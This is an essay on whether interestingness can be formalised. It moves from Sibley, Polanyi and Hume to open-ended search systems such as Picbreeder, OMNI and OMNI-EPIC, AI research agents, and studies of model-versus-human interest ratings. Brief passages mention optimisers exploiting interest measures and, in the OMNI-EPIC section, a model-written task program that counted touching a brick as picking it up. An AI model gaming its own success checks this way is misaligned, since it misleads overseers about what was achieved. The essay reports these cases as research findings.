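Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, accepted that the vase is delicate because of its colour and curve. But he argued that no description of them, however full, could oblige someone who hadn't seen the vase to agree that it was delicate.

Unlike delicacy, most loose concepts have features that can only count in their favour. Nobody has an exact definition of intelligence, but being good at chess is evidence of it, and after enough evidence of that sort it would be unreasonable to deny that a person is intelligent. No number of features typical of delicacy can establish that a work is delicate. Pale colours and gentle curves are also typical of insipid things, and a shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. Sibley thought that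 neither a richer vocabulary nor a vast collection of colour samples would help, because a slight change to a work might change whether it is delicate.

Sibley did allow negative rules. If a painting consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey, it can't be garish. Graffiti's filters are rules of this sort, since they throw out dull inequalities, and mathematicians then decide which of the rest are interesting.

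Sibley did not include "interesting" in his list of aesthetic terms, and he set aside how people judge a work's overall merit, which is arguably closer to interest than a quality like delicacy is. But features of theorems behave much as he described. Fermat's last theorem has a short statement and an enormous proof, but so do curiosities like the theorems about proofs of "0 = 1".

Sibley's argument rules out less than it seems to. If delicacy depends on visible features, two identical pictures must be equally delicate, so for any one viewer in a settled frame of mind there is some function from the features to the verdict. In principle, a table could list that viewer's verdict on each of the about $10^{39,457}$ possible pictures of 128 by 128 pixels in 256 shades of grey. Sibley could fairly reply that a table isn't a rule, and that somebody with taste would have to fill it in. He was therefore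 denying that there are conditions which a person without taste could learn and apply with confidence.

Sibley described a person with no sensitivity who studies many examples, works out generalisations and, with some shrewd guessing, might "frequently say the right things". A slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any time. Sibley's point was that this man guesses that things are delicate and never sees it, but he also admitted that taste can be predictable without being governed by rules. The man's generalisations might predict taste quite well, but they would work very badly as a target, because a search for whatever he rates highest would keep finding objects with the slight changes that fool him.

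### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain why people with good judgement can't write down how they judge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that we know some things we cannot tell. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how. People recognise a friend at a glance, but almost any description of the friend's face would also fit millions of strangers. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

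Polanyi's explanation was that we rely on the clues while attending to the whole, and lose sight of the whole if we turn our attention to the clues. He thought that scientists choose problems in the same way. When they call a problem good, they are claiming, before they know the answer, that they can find it and that it will be worth the effort. He added that all attempts to write strict rules for getting from observations to general laws had failed.

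Polanyi also linked this ability to a paradox from Plato's *Meno*, in which searching for anything seems absurd because a person either already knows what they are looking for or wouldn't recognise it. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, objects that one can escape the paradox without tacit knowledge. That seems right, because people often know how to test an answer before they have it. Someone looking for a factor of 4,294,967,297 can test 641 by division without knowing beforehand that it will work. But this only explains how we can search for an answer, and Polanyi's harder question was how we can tell which answers are worth searching for.

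Polanyi's own evidence shows that a rule can exist even though the person following it can't state it. In one experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to expect the shock at the right syllables. When asked, they named the wrong ones, but the psychologists could state the rule because they had the list of syllables.

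Cycling also depends on tacit knowledge. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that, to stay upright at a given angle of lean, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. He observed that knowing this doesn't help anybody to ride, but an engineer could still use it to build a robot that rides. Programmers got machines to recognise faces without finding a rule. They trained neural networks on huge numbers of photographs without specifying which features to use, and the networks became very good at recognising people. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to teach a machine by example, but it gives little reason to think that the machine can't learn.

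Polanyi thought that a complete formalisation would destroy art by turning it into a set of mathematical operations. That is a reason not to want one, but a mathematician with thousands of new papers to sort might want one anyway.

In the same year, Polanyi (1962) came fairly close to offering a formula himself. In *The Republic of Science*, he divided the scientific value of a contribution into its accuracy, its systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of its subject. He wrote that physics makes up for the dullness of lifeless matter with its accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology makes up for having less of both with a more interesting subject. However, he gave no weights, and the list is as circular as many of AM's rules because interest is one of its three ingredients.

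### Breeding pictures

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, turned doubts like these into a general theory of discovery in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps leading to a great discovery seldom resemble it. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Anyone who scored inventions by their resemblance to a computer would have rejected the tubes. Stanley and Lehman think people can often sense which ideas are promising "stepping stones" even when they can't say where those ideas will lead.

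Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley helped to create, which ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed visitors a set of images, let them pick the ones they liked, and bred new images from those. A small neural network generated each image by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the site bred new images by making random changes to the network. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed further. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images after seven years. The great majority of images that such networks can produce are meaningless blobs, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), yet the users found thousands of interesting ones.

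The best-known Picbreeder image is a skull, which took only 74 generations to evolve from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same software. This time the program chose the parents instead of a person, favouring the images that most resembled the target. It reached only the simpler targets, and with much larger networks than the originals. Since the software had produced all six images before, Woolley and Stanley blamed the objective of matching a target.

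This is good evidence that resemblance to a distant goal can be a bad guide. It doesn't show that objectives are useless, because gradient descent, a different method of adjusting the networks, can reproduce Picbreeder images well if the network's layout is fixed beforehand. But gradient descent also needs a target image, and nobody could have supplied the skull before the users found it.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about formulas for interest, since likeness to a skull was never meant to be one. Picbreeder did lead Stanley to such a formula, novelty search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that he was breeding an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like car wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had never set out to make, and the surprise gave him the idea. Novelty search has the weakness seen when robots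 wandered off outside the maze. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) says the main challenge for searches of this kind is to quantify "interestingness", because things can usually differ in ways that are unlikely to lead anywhere.

It is also unclear whether Picbreeder's users sensed that any image was promising. Woolley and Stanley say that users chose the skull's ancestors because they found the images appealing in themselves. Appealing images may make better stepping stones, or the crescent may just have been a lucky one among thousands of appealing images. To find out, one would have to know what happens when something other than a person chooses the images.

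Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its users with vision-language models, which can take in images as well as text. Ten of these agents worked in parallel. In each session, an agent chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations, then published one result. The human collection looked more evocative and more diverse to Earle and colleagues, and people seemed to make bolder jumps. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The models went from an abstract bird to a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

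The difference between the collections was harder to measure than to see. Earle and colleagues scored each collection on how widely its images varied in appearance and in meaning, and on how well they depicted 1,824 everyday things.

| Who chose the images | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning | Everyday things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Vision-language models | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
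| The same, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

The standard models did hardly better than chance on variety. Either they chose badly or the scores failed to measure what good choices add. The last row suggests that the scores are partly at fault, because giving the agents many different personalities raised all three scores but also spread nondescript, noisy images through the collection.

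### Theories of creativity with a space left for value

Researchers have produced precise theories of creativity, which might contain a definition of interest. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She described creative people as exploring a "conceptual space", such as the melodies a style of music permits, or as transforming the space by changing its rules.

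Geraint Wiggins put Boden's account into symbols in 2006. Let $U$ contain everything that anyone could possibly come up with. A set of rules $R$ picks out the conceptual space, another set $T$ describes how a particular creator moves around, and a third set $E$ evaluates what the creator finds. In simplified notation, the space and the valuable items are

$$C = \{x \in U : R \text{ permits } x\}, \qquad V = \{x \in U : E \text{ values } x\}.$$

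Wiggins could then define two ways a creator can fail. If $C$ and $V$ have nothing in common, the creator is working in a barren style and needs new rules. If they overlap but $T$ never leads to the overlap, the style is fine and the creator needs to search differently. He also showed that transforming a space is itself an exploration of possible sets of rules, and that this exploration needs its own evaluation.

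These distinctions are useful, but they work whatever $E$ contains. If $E$ rated melodies highly for having a prime number of notes, every definition would still make sense. Wiggins wanted a framework for comparing creative systems, so he left it to others to specify $E$.

Graeme Ritchie, who with Hanna had complained about the obscurity of AM, proposed a set of criteria for deciding whether a program is creative. They start from two ratings between 0 and 1 for each item $x$ that the program produces. One, $\mathrm{typ}(x)$, is how typical the item is of its genre, and the other, $\mathrm{val}(x)$, is how good it is. One of the criteria asks whether enough of the program's results $B$ are both good and unusual:

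$$\frac{\#\{x \in B : \mathrm{val}(x) > \gamma \text{ and } \mathrm{typ}(x) < \beta\}}{\#B} > \theta.$$

Suppose a program writes 100 limericks and readers find 12 of them good but untypical. The program passes if $\theta$ is 0.1. With stricter readers it might fail, and the formula doesn't specify which readers to ask. We could replace $\mathrm{val}$ with compression progress or a language model's opinion, but Ritchie's criteria give no reason to prefer either, because they start from value judgements that somebody has already made.

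### A learned model is a formula too

Zhang and colleagues point out that programs optimising handwritten measures of interest have repeatedly produced rubbish. People, however, seem to judge interest without a definition, much as the American judge Potter Stewart said of obscenity, "I know it when I see it". The researchers therefore expect little from further attempts to write down the criteria, and use a language model instead.

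Past attempts to formalise interest have gone badly, as the noisy television, the endless ciphers and the long chains of "0 = 0" illustrate. But these are mainly failures of formulas as targets, and they don't prove that nobody will succeed. Until the 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a mechanical procedure when they saw one but had no agreed definition. Kurt Gödel found Alonzo Church's proposed definition unsatisfactory. Then Alan Turing published another, based on a simple imaginary machine, which convinced Gödel and has satisfied nearly everybody since. Interest looks harder to define because it depends on the observer's goals and knowledge, whereas whether a procedure is mechanical does not, but the example should still make us hesitate to call interest indefinable.

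There is a more awkward problem for this argument. A trained network is itself a mathematical function. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 for some of their experiments. It contains 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, and calculates its output from these and the text in front of it, by arithmetic. If we fix the weights $w$ and the wording of the question $q$, and ask how likely the model is to answer "interesting" about an item $x$, we get

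$$I(x) = f_w(q, x),$$

which is as much a formula as anything of Schmidhuber's. Printing the weights would take perhaps 300 million pages, but they are finite and exact. Anyone who says that interest can't be formalised, and then recommends a language model, must mean something narrower.

People who argue that interest cannot be reduced to a rule might mean that no short definition will work, that no definition will be legible enough for a person to see why one item scores above another, or that every definition will fail once an agent optimises for it. These claims are independent. Compression progress is short and legible, but an agent can still exploit it. The scoring programs that EvoAbstract evolved are also short, but reading them doesn't explain why they work.

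A language model is large and hard to interpret. Its size may help it cover more cases than a handwritten rule, but it may still have blind spots, like those of Sibley's man without taste, that make it unreliable when optimised. The case for a learned model therefore has to rest on how well it performs. Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that nobody has yet written a short formula that is safe to optimise, and it would be surprising if somebody did soon.

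In *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that creativity must be explicable, because the brain is a physical object and a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. Some program must therefore be able to do whatever a creative person does. But he thinks nobody will write that program until philosophers explain how people create knowledge, and that improving programs at the tasks they already perform won't produce it. On this view, the formulas have failed because we don't understand creativity yet, and a model that imitates people's choices would not supply the missing explanation.

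Deutsch illustrates the difficulty with the example of a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter. Whoever orders the program can't list the acceptable explanations, because any explanation on the list would no longer be new. But a specification doesn't have to be a list. Proof-checking software can verify a proof that no one had thought of before. We have no similar checker for good explanations or interesting questions, so the difficulty again lies in evaluating the results.

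OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its model produced without anybody having explained creativity. The papers are evidence against Deutsch's claim that understanding has to come first. However, mathematicians had already chosen the problems, so the papers don't show that a machine can choose them.

### Hume's true judges

A standard may be possible without a formula. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume tried to reconcile two beliefs that most people hold. The first is that taste can't be disputed, since beauty is a feeling in the observer. The second is that some judgements of taste are absurd, such as Hume's example of thinking the minor poet John Ogilby as good as Milton.

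Hume didn't think that anyone could deduce the rules of art by pure reasoning. He saw them as generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. If readers love a poem that breaks a rule, either they love it for its other qualities or the rule is wrong.

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what rules are for. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them both until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume compares finding the key to finding a rule, because it proves to bystanders that the two men were right. But the men would have been right even if nobody had found the key.

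Hume's standard is "the joint verdict" of true judges. A true judge has good sense, sensitivity to small differences, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five, and it may be hard to agree on who does, but Hume insists that this is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other.

Scholars dispute what Hume's standard of taste is. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of several in the essay, including a rule, a decision, an ideal spectator and the test of time. A program could apply a rule directly. If the standard is a decision by actual critics, the program would have to predict that decision. If it is the test of time, nobody can be sure of a new work's merit for about a century.

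A language model is a strong candidate on some of Hume's five criteria. It has trained on far more writing than any critic could read, which ought to count as practice and comparison. We could test its delicacy, as the cask tested the wine-tasters, by hiding a subtle flaw in a proof and checking whether the model finds it. Prejudice is more worrying. Hume wanted a judge to consider only the work itself, but a model may rate a theorem highly because it has memorised that the theorem is famous.

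The deeper obstacle is that Hume's judges have feelings about what they judge, and the standard consists of those feelings. If a model feels nothing, it can't be one of these judges, however well it meets Hume's five criteria. It could still predict their verdict, and for sorting papers a good prediction might be enough. The prediction would be useful only as long as some people kept judging for themselves.

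Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, cite Hume and take citations as the joint verdict of scientists. They define a paper's impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive over all future years. They then trained language models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The models saw only titles, abstracts and dates, so authors' names could not affect their choices. The best model chose correctly in 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 69.7 percent before training. It scored 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, which came after the training data, so it had evidently learned more than which old papers were highly cited. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6 percent on the original test.

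These models predict citations well, but Hume would hardly have accepted citations as his standard. He wanted the verdict of a few qualified critics, whereas anyone who publishes can cite, and some people cite a paper because it is fashionable or as an example of a mistake. He also trusted lasting admiration over early success, and a paper from 2025 is too new for its citations to show whether admiration for it will last.

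Polanyi's account of scientific opinion comes closer to describing a joint verdict. He observed that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and the scientists who do that work can judge work a little further away. Through these overlaps, astronomers and doctors come to share standards that no single person could apply to both fields. Polanyi admitted that such a network sometimes suppresses good original work. Other chemists dismissed his own theory of how gases stick to solids for decades before accepting it, and a model that had perfectly learned their early judgements would have rejected it too.

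Even perfect judges would not always agree. Hume thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences was a mistake. A model trained on the preferences of readers at all three ages might recommend Horace to everyone, which would suit only the forty-year-olds.

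## Using a language model to choose what is interesting

Learning progress can show which tasks an agent is able to get better at, but not which of them are worth getting better at. OMNI, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, asks a language model about that. It repeats four steps while the agent trains:

1. It estimates learning progress on every task by comparing the agent's recent success rate with its success rate over a longer period.
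2. It shows the language model which tasks the agent can already do and asks which of the others are interesting.
3. It multiplies the sampling weight of every dull task by 0.001.
4. It draws tasks at random in proportion to their weights and trains the agent on them.

The weight of a task $g$ is therefore

$$w(g) = \mathrm{LP}(g) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model calls } g \text{ interesting,} \\ 0.001 & \text{if the model calls } g \text{ dull,} \end{cases}$$

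where $\mathrm{LP}(g)$ is the learning progress. An impossible task gets little or no practice even if the model calls it interesting, because the agent never improves at it. An easy variation on a mastered task gets very little practice however fast the agent would improve. The list of mastered tasks keeps growing, so a task that the model calls interesting early in training can become dull later.

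Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Of the 1,128 tasks, 15 were interesting, 90 were dull and 1,023 were impossible. An agent that chose tasks at random would practise an interesting one about once in 75 attempts. If the agent were improving equally fast at all 105 possible tasks, choosing by learning progress alone would raise this to one attempt in seven, and adding a judge that made no mistakes would raise it to more than 99 in 100. The real gain is smaller because the agent can't make a tool until it has learned to gather the materials.

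They ran similar comparisons in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated household. The table gives the number of tasks the agents learned, counting only the interesting ones for Crafter and all tasks for the other two.

| Environment | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
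| AI2-THOR | 13 | 2 | 0 |

In Crafter, learning progress contributed slightly more than the language model did. In the other two environments the language model made the bigger difference.

These are early results from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But the test would still be limited, because Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which Crafter tasks were dull, and most of these were numerical repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood after learning to collect one. They also made the "oracle" used as a perfect judge for comparison. To do well, the language model mainly had to recognise when one task was nearly the same as another.

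Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule, which turned each task's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treated tasks with similar embeddings as redundant. It did as well as OMNI on the numerical repeats but worse on compound tasks, which join simpler ones together, so the language model does add something beyond comparing embeddings. But even on compound tasks, the model is still spotting redundancy. It doesn't take much taste to see that an agent should stop rearranging silverware, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model could choose between two tasks that are both new.

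### Letting the model write the tasks

In OMNI, an agent could practise only the kinds of task that its environment already allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened this restriction by having language models write each task as a program, including the simulated world where it takes place. The system starts from three tasks that people described: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.

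Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads related tasks, up to five that a simulated robot has learned and up to five that it has failed, and proposes a new one in plain English. It then writes the program for the task, including a reward to train the robot and a separate test of success. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and classifies it as interesting or not. If it is not, the system discards it. Otherwise the robot trains on the task, starting from the skills of an earlier robot that mastered something similar, and the task goes into the archive as a success or a failure.

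Faldor and colleagues added the separate judge because the first model could not read the whole archive at once, and because evaluating a solution is often easier for a model than producing one. They compare the process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then checking the rest of the literature.

The system seems to learn from its archive. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed to cross an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

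It is less clear how much the judge contributes. GPT-4o's instructions are lenient, since it should accept a task that meets any one of five conditions: the task is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful according to humans. In one run the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, while the judge rejected only one. There may have been little to reject because the first model was also instructed to propose interesting tasks. But two consecutive tasks in that run required the robot to push a two-metre cube into a circular zone on a flat surface 50 metres square. They differed mainly in where the robot started and whether the attempt ended when the cube arrived. The repeat may have been the task that the judge rejected, or another attempt after a failure. If the judge accepted it as a new task, it missed the kind of redundancy it was meant to catch.

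To measure the effect of asking for interesting tasks, Faldor and colleagues removed the judge and every such request. The tasks became significantly less varied in long runs, where the researchers skipped training and assumed the robot always succeeded. In shorter runs with real training, the difference was not always significant. They measured variety by plotting embeddings of the tasks on a grid and counting the occupied squares, which shows how much the tasks differ but not whether the differences matter.

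Their other measure counts the learned tasks that a language model labels as interesting, given those already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than the reduced versions, and every task it learned was labelled interesting. This is close to circular, because one language model is labelling tasks that another had already filtered for interestingness.

*OMNI-EPIC* includes a study in which 50 people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the system 72.7 percent of the time. The study did not ask them whether the task was interesting. Gangloff criticises OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and some automated research systems for taking their idea of interest from a language model without comparing it with what people select.

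### Research agents that grade their own ideas

Systems that generate research ideas use the same step, usually with a numerical score instead of a yes or no. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. It builds an archive of ideas and explains why each is worth pursuing. It then rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, and searches the literature to discard any too close to published work.

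Another part of the system, the Automated Reviewer, judges the finished papers by combining five reviews by a language model into a decision to accept or reject. On papers from 2025, which it can't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 percent. In an earlier experiment at a different conference, one group of human reviewers predicted another group's decisions equally well. However, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17 percent of those it had accepted, while for the human reviewers these two figures were reversed. The Automated Reviewer is therefore much less useful for sorting thousands of machine-written papers than its matching accuracy suggests, because it would let through about half of the bad ones.

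People also helped with the choosing. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then sent three papers to a conference workshop without editing them. Only one scored above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance.

Newer systems often use model judges from several companies. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) describes a generator that traces how several lines of research developed and combines them. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, scored its ideas 6.36 out of 10 for novelty and 5.71 for significance, the highest scores of any automatic method in the comparison. Using three judges makes the scores less dependent on one model's biases, but it wouldn't correct a bias that all three shared.

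According to *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), developers usually present an idea generator with its own prompt and judge, and it is easy to trust such judges too much unless someone checks them against peer review. In the benchmark's comparison of eight systems running on the same strong language model, nearly all the ideas scored high for validity and feasibility, so those scores did little to separate the systems and the ranking depended mostly on novelty.

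Some researchers have models predict an outcome that can be checked, instead of asking them whether an idea is interesting. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes pairs of competing ideas from public leaderboards and trains a language model to predict which would score higher on a benchmark. The predictions can be checked against recorded scores, but the method only works for ideas aimed at an existing benchmark. Tong and colleagues relied on citations instead, and used their citation judge as the reward for training another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas rather than just filter them. Its ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of strong general models.

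*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents choose well among their own ideas. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five cheap experiments as a single researcher and five as a team. It forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked each group of five. Other agents then ran nearly all of the 415 proposed experiments, including those ranked last, and three models audited the results.

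The auditors and a check of the literature classed 194 of the agents' experiments as sound, valuable and new, but the agents were less good at ranking their proposals. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' research into each topic did not measurably improve their forecasts either, since a fresh copy of the same model did about as well with only the paper and the five proposals. With only seven papers, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage, and because the auditors were also language models, it doesn't show which experiments people would have valued most.

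AI laboratories do not seem to have handed the larger choices to agents yet. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at agents inside four leading laboratories. METR found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

### Is human interest the right target for a machine?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to asking what a human would want to learn next, because a task that teaches a person a great deal may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. This objection would still apply to OMNI even if its language model matched human judgement perfectly.

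In OMNI's experiments, the language model treated an agent that had learned to "collect wood" as already able to "gather wood", and so classified the new task as dull. The two instructions mean the same thing to an English speaker, but the agent did not know English and still had to learn any instruction that contained an unfamiliar word. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mistake by changing the prompt, which they could do because they understood the agent well enough to see what had gone wrong. People may not understand a more complicated learner that well.

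The dull tasks in Crafter raise the same issue. They distracted the agent that followed learning progress because it was getting better at them. An agent that can't count might learn something from collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. By Herrmann and Schmidhuber's standard, such a task could be interesting to the agent, but OMNI selected tasks by what people care about instead. The Crafter results count only the tasks that Zhang and colleagues considered interesting, so they can't show that selecting tasks this way was good for the agent's learning in general.

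The results from BabyAI and AI2-THOR are better evidence, because every learned task counted there and OMNI still did much better. In OMNI-EPIC, robots that built on earlier robots' skills learned a larger share of the tasks than robots that started from scratch, and the gap widened as the run went on. The tasks the language model chose were evidently useful preparation for later ones. So human interest seems to be a reasonable guide for these learners, at least in simulated worlds that people designed around things like kitchens, bridges and footballs.

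Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue that a language model has no privileged view of its own learning frontier, meaning the data it will soon be able to compress, and can only assess data from the outside, as it would for any other learner. This matters less in OMNI, where the learner is a separate network whose progress the system measures directly, so the language model only has to judge which of the learnable tasks are worthwhile. OMNI-EPIC gives the language model a record of what the robot has learned and failed to learn, which similarly provides information about the learner's progress.

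The archive can help the model only if it records what actually happened. In the long experiment that skipped training, the model proposed clearing a building site by picking up bricks, planks and scrap metal and putting them in bins. The robot could drive, turn and jump, but it couldn't pick anything up. The model's program counted touching a brick as picking it up. The researchers assumed that every task succeeded, so the archive contained no failures that could correct the model.

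Researchers can also give the judging model information about what the learner can and can't do. *HARPA* (2025) describes a model that scores research proposals after reading a profile of the agent that will carry them out, including its computing budget, its access to data and whether people may help. MAGELLAN, the system for estimating progress across thousands of goals, goes further by training a language model on the agent's actual successes and failures.

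The objection is stronger when the language model is the learner, as in a self-improving system that trains on its own output, because a profile can't list information that the model lacks about itself. A short training trial, like the one in TrajVal, could supply some of that information, but then the choice would be based on measured progress and not on the model's judgement.

People may also want a machine to follow human interest even when something else would teach it faster. Hughes and colleagues say the main historical problem in open-ended search has been producing things that are both novel and interesting to humans. A program that picks out papers for mathematicians should clearly use the mathematicians' interests. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead aim to reach general intelligence through a self-improving process. For that purpose, a task that looks dull but makes the machine more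 capable would be a good choice.

Human taste might still fail both purposes in a subject that nobody has explored. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that a language model could tell a promising direction from a dead end there, since it learned its taste from what people had written about other subjects. Human scientists have arguably entered every new field in the same position, and their taste was often good enough to get started, but they could also revise it as they worked. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model might do something similar by reading a growing archive of discoveries, so that its judgement extends well beyond human data. They couldn't find OMNI-EPIC's environments anywhere online, which is weak evidence of novelty, but they leave the question of whether the model's judgement can extend that far to future research.

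Kanke's agents mostly stayed close to familiar ideas. Model reviewers found that only 5 percent of the experiments opened a direction that the original paper had merely suggested, and 44 percent of all proposals matched a list of obvious follow-ups. For one paper, the four larger models always wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team. But the models differed a great deal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of, and these experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

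## How closely models' judgements match people's

Researchers working on OMNI and its successors rarely checked their models' judgements of interest against people's. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) did, using problems from mathematics contests.

Sixty-three people with some college mathematics took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Of the 18 problems in the study, eight came from American school contests and eight were hand-written variants of those. In one original, Lucius counts backward by sevens from 100 and the solver must find his tenth number, or his fifth in the variant. The last two problems were controls, one hard and one trivial ("What is 28 + 13?"). Each person saw both controls and one version of each contest problem, thought about each problem for at least a minute, and rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to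 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

### Average ratings

For each problem, Mishra and colleagues compared the average human rating with each model's average. They measured agreement by $R^2$, the square of the correlation, which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one set of averages from the other and 0 if it doesn't help at all. For interest, $R^2$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. Two random halves of the human raters agreed with each other with an $R^2$ of 0.72, which served as the noise ceiling.

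The best model scored above the ceiling, but it had an easier task, so its score doesn't show that it predicts people's tastes better than other people do. The models predicted the average of all the participants, which is less noisy than the average of half of them used for the ceiling. The usual statistical correction suggests that a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.92. The problems were also easy to tell apart, such as a puzzle about paths through a grid and the less interesting task of counting backward by sevens.

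Even so, the agreement is fairly good. The Mistral family, which includes the small model Mistral 7B, came closest to people on interest, ahead of the most capable models. However, it was mostly poor at judging how difficult people would find a problem.

### The spread of opinion

A model can match people's average rating without matching how much they disagree. Suppose five people rate a problem 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and a model rates it 50 every time. Both sets of ratings average 50, but the model's would have to move by 18 points on average to match the people's. The table gives this quantity, called the Wasserstein distance, for some of the models. The last column gives the $R^2$ between a rater's own scores for interest and for difficulty.

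| Rater | Distance from people's ratings | Interest against difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People (one half against the other) | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Mistral 7B comes closest to the spread of human judgements, but this may be partly because the random variation in its answers is about as large as the variation among people. Its distance from the human spread fell from 19.0 to 12.4 when the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was raised from 0.3 to 1.0.

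Mixing several models worked better. The best pool, made up of o3 and three Mistral models, had a distance of 9.1 from people's judgements, about the same as the distance between two halves of the people. Mishra and colleagues had tried over 4,000 combinations, so some pool was bound to do well by chance. But when they chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest, the distance was still 9.1, although the winning combination changed. Variety mattered more than capability, since GPT-5 and o3 together had a distance of 20.6, hardly better than either alone.

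A teacher could use a pool of this kind to tell when a class will probably disagree about a problem, but not to tell which pupils would like it.

### Difficulty and reasons

People's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average $R^2$ of 0.47 and large differences between individuals. For most of the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, $R^2$ was 0.9 or more.

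Part of this gap may be an artefact. The human figure comes from one person's single ratings, whereas a model's ratings were probably averaged over its 20 answers first, which removes noise that would otherwise weaken the correlation. If the gap is real, these models would add little as judges, because they nearly equate interest with difficulty, and a program can measure difficulty more easily by counting how often a solver fails.

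The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought about contest problems they later judged interesting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that length might serve as a proxy for interest. But the models also wrote more about problems they judged difficult, so length may only reflect difficulty. The link between length and interest disappeared for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which were harder.

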